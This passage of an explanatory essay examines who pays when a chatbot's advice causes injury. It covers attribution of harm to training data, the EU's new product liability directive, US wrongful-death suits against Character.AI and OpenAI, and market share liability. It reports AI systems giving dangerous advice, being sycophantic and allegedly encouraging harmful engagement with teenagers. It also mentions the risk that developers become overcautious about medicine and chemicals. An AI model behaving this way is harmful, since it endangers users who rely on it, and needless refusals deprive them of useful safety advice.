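Another objection to charging data sources is that they may not have consented. The Shapley value comes from a theory about players who cooperate to produce something. SOCAN's project would use only music whose creators have agreed to take part, so songwriters can decide whether the royalties are worth it. The people who posted the joke did not agree to train a chatbot, let alone to share the cost of its mistakes. If a public post could lead to a bill years later, cautious people might stop giving advice online, including good advice.

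Most important, a source's contribution to a harm does not measure its fault. Even if C's supplier had warned the developer in writing not to combine its dataset with unfiltered forum posts, the supplier would still owe 8, because the warning would not enter the calculation. A forum would likewise owe the same amount whether its moderators had tried to delete the joke or had promoted it. Multiplying each share by a score for carelessness would bring fault into the formula, but the shares would no longer add up to the harm. Someone would still have to judge how careless each party had been, and that judgment would largely determine what each one owed.

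### Insurance, curation and contracts between firms

The best way to answer these objections is to use contribution values before anyone is injured, and only between organizations that have agreed to them. A developer's insurer could charge a higher premium if a dataset substantially increased the rate of dangerous answers in tests. The estimate would only have to be accurate enough to price a risk. If it were wrong, a company would lose some money, but the author of a post would not be blamed.

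Values could also determine where a developer has to be careful. If C is dangerous when combined with any forum that contains the joke, the developer should examine C first and test the model again after adding it. This duty would fall on the party that can filter the data, and a rough ranking of large sources would be enough to set priorities.

Contracts are probably the most promising use. A developer and the vendors of five fine-tuning datasets could agree in advance on a set of test questions, a measure of harm, a rule for duplicates and an independent expert to do the calculation. Five datasets can form 32 groups, counting the empty one, so the expert could fine-tune a model on every group, several times each to average out chance. Wang and colleagues designed their scheme for a small number of owners like this, and the parties' agreement would provide the consent that Diehl and Wilson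 consider necessary. The contract could also take fault into account, on terms both sides had accepted, by reducing the share of a vendor that had given a clear warning.

Public summaries of training data would help little with paying or charging data sources, since they don't even have to name the vendors. Zhang and colleagues mention data providers who want to estimate their own contribution so they can be paid, but these providers would also need the other sources' data. Firms could give each other access to this data by contract.

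Even an agreed formula may be unfair, because a large developer could make a small vendor accept one that favors the developer. The agreement would also bind only the firms that signed it. It could settle how they share the cost of compensation, but not whether the injured user has a claim or against whom.

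## Product liability without tracing the data

Whether an injured user has a claim, and against whom, depends mainly on product liability law. Where this liability is strict, a manufacturer has to compensate people injured by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the user has to prove that it was unsafe and that this caused the injury, but not which training documents made it unsafe.

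### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Chatbots already on the market by then stay under the old rules until a substantial update makes them new products. The recitals in an earlier print of the same law, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), include AI systems and cloud services, and define an AI system's provider as its manufacturer.

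The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses, such as the cost of following a chatbot's bad tax advice.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider foreseeable use, including careless use and use by children, and whether the product can keep learning after release. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer surprised by an effect like the sycophancy in Blank and colleagues'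 experiment might not be careless, but surprise alone would not defeat a claim.

It is less clear whether bad advice can be a defect. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's advice is also just information, but the newspaper printed a fixed text, while a chatbot produces its advice by running, and the recitals recognize that software can cause damage "through its execution". Lawmakers named AI systems as products, so they probably did not mean to exclude most of what chatbots do, but the courts will have to decide.

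### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, if the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. Under the recitals, disclosure can include documents that the company would have to create by compiling what it has. A court could therefore order a developer to list the training texts that recommend a particular mixture of chemicals, unless it considered the request too broad.

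Article 10 adds several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

| What has happened, or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | Causal link |
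| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last presumption was written with systems like chatbots in mind. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible reason for excessive difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The causal link runs from the defect to the damage, so a court can presume that a chatbot's dangerous advice led to an injury even if nobody knows why the chatbot gave it.

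A developer that failed to publish its training data summary would probably not face the second presumption. The AI Act's summary requirement mainly helps people enforce their rights, so it is hard to describe as a safety rule against physical injury.

### Uneven national laws

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its law on 27 October. Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

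In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't invoke the directive itself against a private company. Judges would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. Finland will also continue to bar the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Germany allows this defense for most products.

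### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that the breach did influence the output.

For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the breaches that counted under the withdrawn proposal included training on data that failed the Act's quality criteria. The proposal would also have let people ask a court for evidence about such a system before suing, if the company had refused to provide it. For example, a hiring system, which is high-risk, might learn mostly from men's applications and reject a qualified woman. The new product liability rules don't cover discrimination, but under the proposal she could have obtained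 records of the training data, shown that the data failed the criteria, and asked the court to presume that this influenced her rejection. She would still have needed a right to damages under national law.

The proposal would have added less for an ordinary chatbot, which usually isn't high-risk. The special access to evidence would not have applied, and the court would have presumed causation only if it found it excessively difficult to prove.

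The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants these to cover testing and development as well as finished products. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, similarly pointed to a lack of protection when companies' experiments harm outsiders. The product liability rules may not help in such cases, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service.

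### The cleaning mixture under these rules

Suppose a small German company launches the household advice app in January 2027. It uses an American developer's model, which learned about the dangerous cleaning mixture from a thousand joke posts. A vendor had sold the developer fine-tuning examples that taught the model to sound confident. A user follows the app's advice and loses €60,000 in income and treatment costs.

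The user can sue the app company as the manufacturer of the app and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, so the user can recover the full €60,000 from either. The directive does not allow this amount to be reduced because third parties posted the jokes, but the user's own carelessness could reduce it.

To prove the defect, the user's lawyer could ask the app the same ordinary question 100 times. If 30 answers recommended the mixture, the lawyer would have strong evidence without needing the training data. If the developer has changed the model since the accident, the lawyer would need the old version or the developer's test results, which the court could order the developer to disclose. The conversation log and medical records could then connect the advice to the injury.

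The defendants may have more use for training records. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the app's design, or instructions from the app company, made the app defective. If the app company had fine-tuned the model, an expert could compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Records of what each company added would help explain any difference.

Under German law the developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defense depends on whether the defect itself could be discovered, not its source. Asking a hundred test questions would have revealed the advice even if no attribution method could trace it, so the developer gains little by showing that the cause was spread across the training data.

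Proving negligent curation matters when a claim falls outside the directive. If a cleaning firm lost a contract because its staff followed the same advice, it would have to rely on other national rules, which often require fault. To show fault, the firm would want to know whether the developer had a list of dangerous mixtures but failed to check the training data against it.

Whichever company compensates the user can try to recover money from the other liable companies under national rules. Germany's previous product liability act, for example, divided the cost mainly by how much each party had contributed to the damage. The developer would have more trouble recovering money from the data vendor. The directive defines a component broadly enough to include intangible items, but a dataset may count as information rather than a product. The vendor could also argue that the developer had asked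 for confident answers.

The developer would have a firmer basis for a claim against the vendor if their contract guaranteed the quality of the data. The developer would still need to show what it had ordered, identify the vendor's examples and, ideally, retrain the model without them to test their effect. This would bring back the problem of tracing the data, but in a dispute between companies that need not delay the user's compensation.

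### The American chatbot lawsuits

In the United States, product liability comes mostly from state law, and courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Character Technologies ran the companion service Character.AI. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

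Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) opens by alleging that developers deliberately design chatbots to seem human in order to blur fiction and reality. A further argument, known as "garbage in, garbage out", relied on training data. Humanoid Liability's *The Ruling That Changed Everything* quotes the allegation that the underlying model had learned from datasets "widely known for toxic conversations, sexually explicit material" and other harmful content.

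In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. The free speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which criticizes the ruling, quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. This gives plaintiffs a reason to emphasize design. A complaint about a missing age check is clearly about the app's design, while an objection to the texts a model learned from is closer to a complaint about ideas. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the training data made the app defective.

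Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and for failure to warn. According to BAM Law's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, the parents object to features that encouraged engagement, such as memory and human-like cues, and allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis hotlines, but acknowledged that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

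These claims don't depend on any particular training document. Training may still matter if the Raines try to prove that OpenAI rewarded engaging answers over safe ones. The evidence would then be reward signals and test results, the kind of records OpenAI used to explain the goblins.

The Raines' case is now part of a larger proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated 12 lawsuits in February and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

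Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also accuse it of collecting and using children's data without proper consent. That accusation concerns how OpenAI obtained the data and doesn't require proof that the data made ChatGPT dangerous.

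### When the developer cannot pay

Holding the developer liable helps an injured person only if the developer has money or insurance. A start-up sued by many people may go bankrupt before it pays any of them.

If a bankrupt company sells its business, the buyer usually acquires it free of most earlier claims. The bankrupt company first pays lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy, and injured people share what is left with other creditors. If $20 million remained for $100 million in claims, each claimant would get 20 cents on the dollar.

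A second defendant is therefore valuable. Garcia argued that Google had contributed to Character.AI's technology, and Conway let her sue Google as the maker of a component. Knowing where a model came from may help an injured person more than knowing what is in its training data, because another model developer is much more likely to have money than the author of a forum post. In the EU, the user of the advice app could seek compensation from whichever company is still solvent. The directive also lets countries use compensation schemes when nobody liable can pay, but doesn't require them to create any.

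If no company in the chain could pay, the user might have to sue the data suppliers. The user would then have to show what effect each supplier's data had, which product liability otherwise makes unnecessary.

### Market share liability

American courts have faced a similar problem with drugs. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, often using the same formula, and after so many years she couldn't identify the one that made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue a group of companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable for damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

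The rule works because overpayments in some cases offset underpayments in others. Suppose that 1,000 people each suffer $1 million in harm and one company sold 30% of the pills. It probably caused about 300 of the injuries, or $300 million in harm. If it pays 30% of each claim, it pays $300 million, even though nobody knows which injuries it caused.

Training data do not fit this pattern well. Each DES victim was harmed by one company's pills, whereas the thousand joke posts all helped to train the same model. Errors in assigning blame don't even out across cases as they can with DES, because the same sources contributed to every injury. Training examples also aren't interchangeable, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad career advice.

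Someone would also have to define the market. If it is only the joke posts, the forums that supplied 450, 300 and 250 of them would owe 45%, 30% and 25% of the damages. If it is all the training text, the forums would owe almost nothing, and websites that never mentioned the mixture would owe most of the damages. The EU's public summaries don't give the figures for either calculation. A drug company could clear itself by showing that it had not sold DES at the time, but a forum could not easily clear itself because it would need access to the model.

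Finally, an injured chatbot user usually knows who made the product, whereas Sindell did not. Market share liability would fit better if several vendors had sold a developer copies of the same defective dataset and the developer had lost the record of whose copy it used. It might also help with a harmful image that any of several similar models could have made, but developers could then have to pay for harm caused by a rival's weaker safeguards.

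### Objections to strict liability

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. Van Sparrentak compares AI companies to a manufacturer that has to pay for the damage when its phone charger explodes. Van Sparrentak has the better argument about compensation, since a fine under the AI Act doesn't pay an injured person's medical bills.

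The directive requires only the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a rare error in answer to a strange question may not count as a defect. A better product elsewhere doesn't by itself prove a defect either. This standard responds to another objection, that a chatbot can produce endless different answers and no developer can make all of them safe. If every mistake led to a lawsuit, developers might refuse to discuss medicine or household chemicals at all, although good advice on these subjects prevents injuries. But the flexible standard also creates uncertainty, because judges will have to decide how many dangerous answers are too many.

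Developers of open models can't withdraw every copy or control how other people use them. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A non-profit that releases a model for free would normally be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app would be liable for the model's defects and could not recover the compensation it pays from the non-profit under the directive. A cautious company might therefore prefer a commercial model whose developer promises to share the cost of claims, even if the open model's training data are much easier to inspect.

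One argument for this rule is that the app company earns money from the product and can test it before release. The exemption would be harder to justify for a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its other services, and courts may decide that giving the model away for this purpose is commercial activity.

Small companies are also exposed to liability. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who builds software, thinks the new rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that make their own software. A small app company could owe the full €60,000 for a defect in a model it cannot retrain. It could seek the money from the model's developer, but a large developer may have used its bargaining power to rule this out in the contract. The directive protects small suppliers of software components whose customers agree not to pursue them for the money, but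 it has no matching protection for a small company that depends on a large supplier.

Insurance can spread the cost of liability, but insurers may charge a small company a lot to cover a model they can't examine. Exempting small companies altogether would leave some injured people with nobody to sue, particularly if the original developer was also exempt. A fairer rule might stop large developers from using standard contracts to avoid paying for defects in their models.

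Strict liability could also discourage developers from keeping training records, since they might help claimants and a court cannot order a company to disclose evidence it does not have. But a developer without records would find it harder to rebut a presumption, blame the app company's changes or recover money from a vendor.
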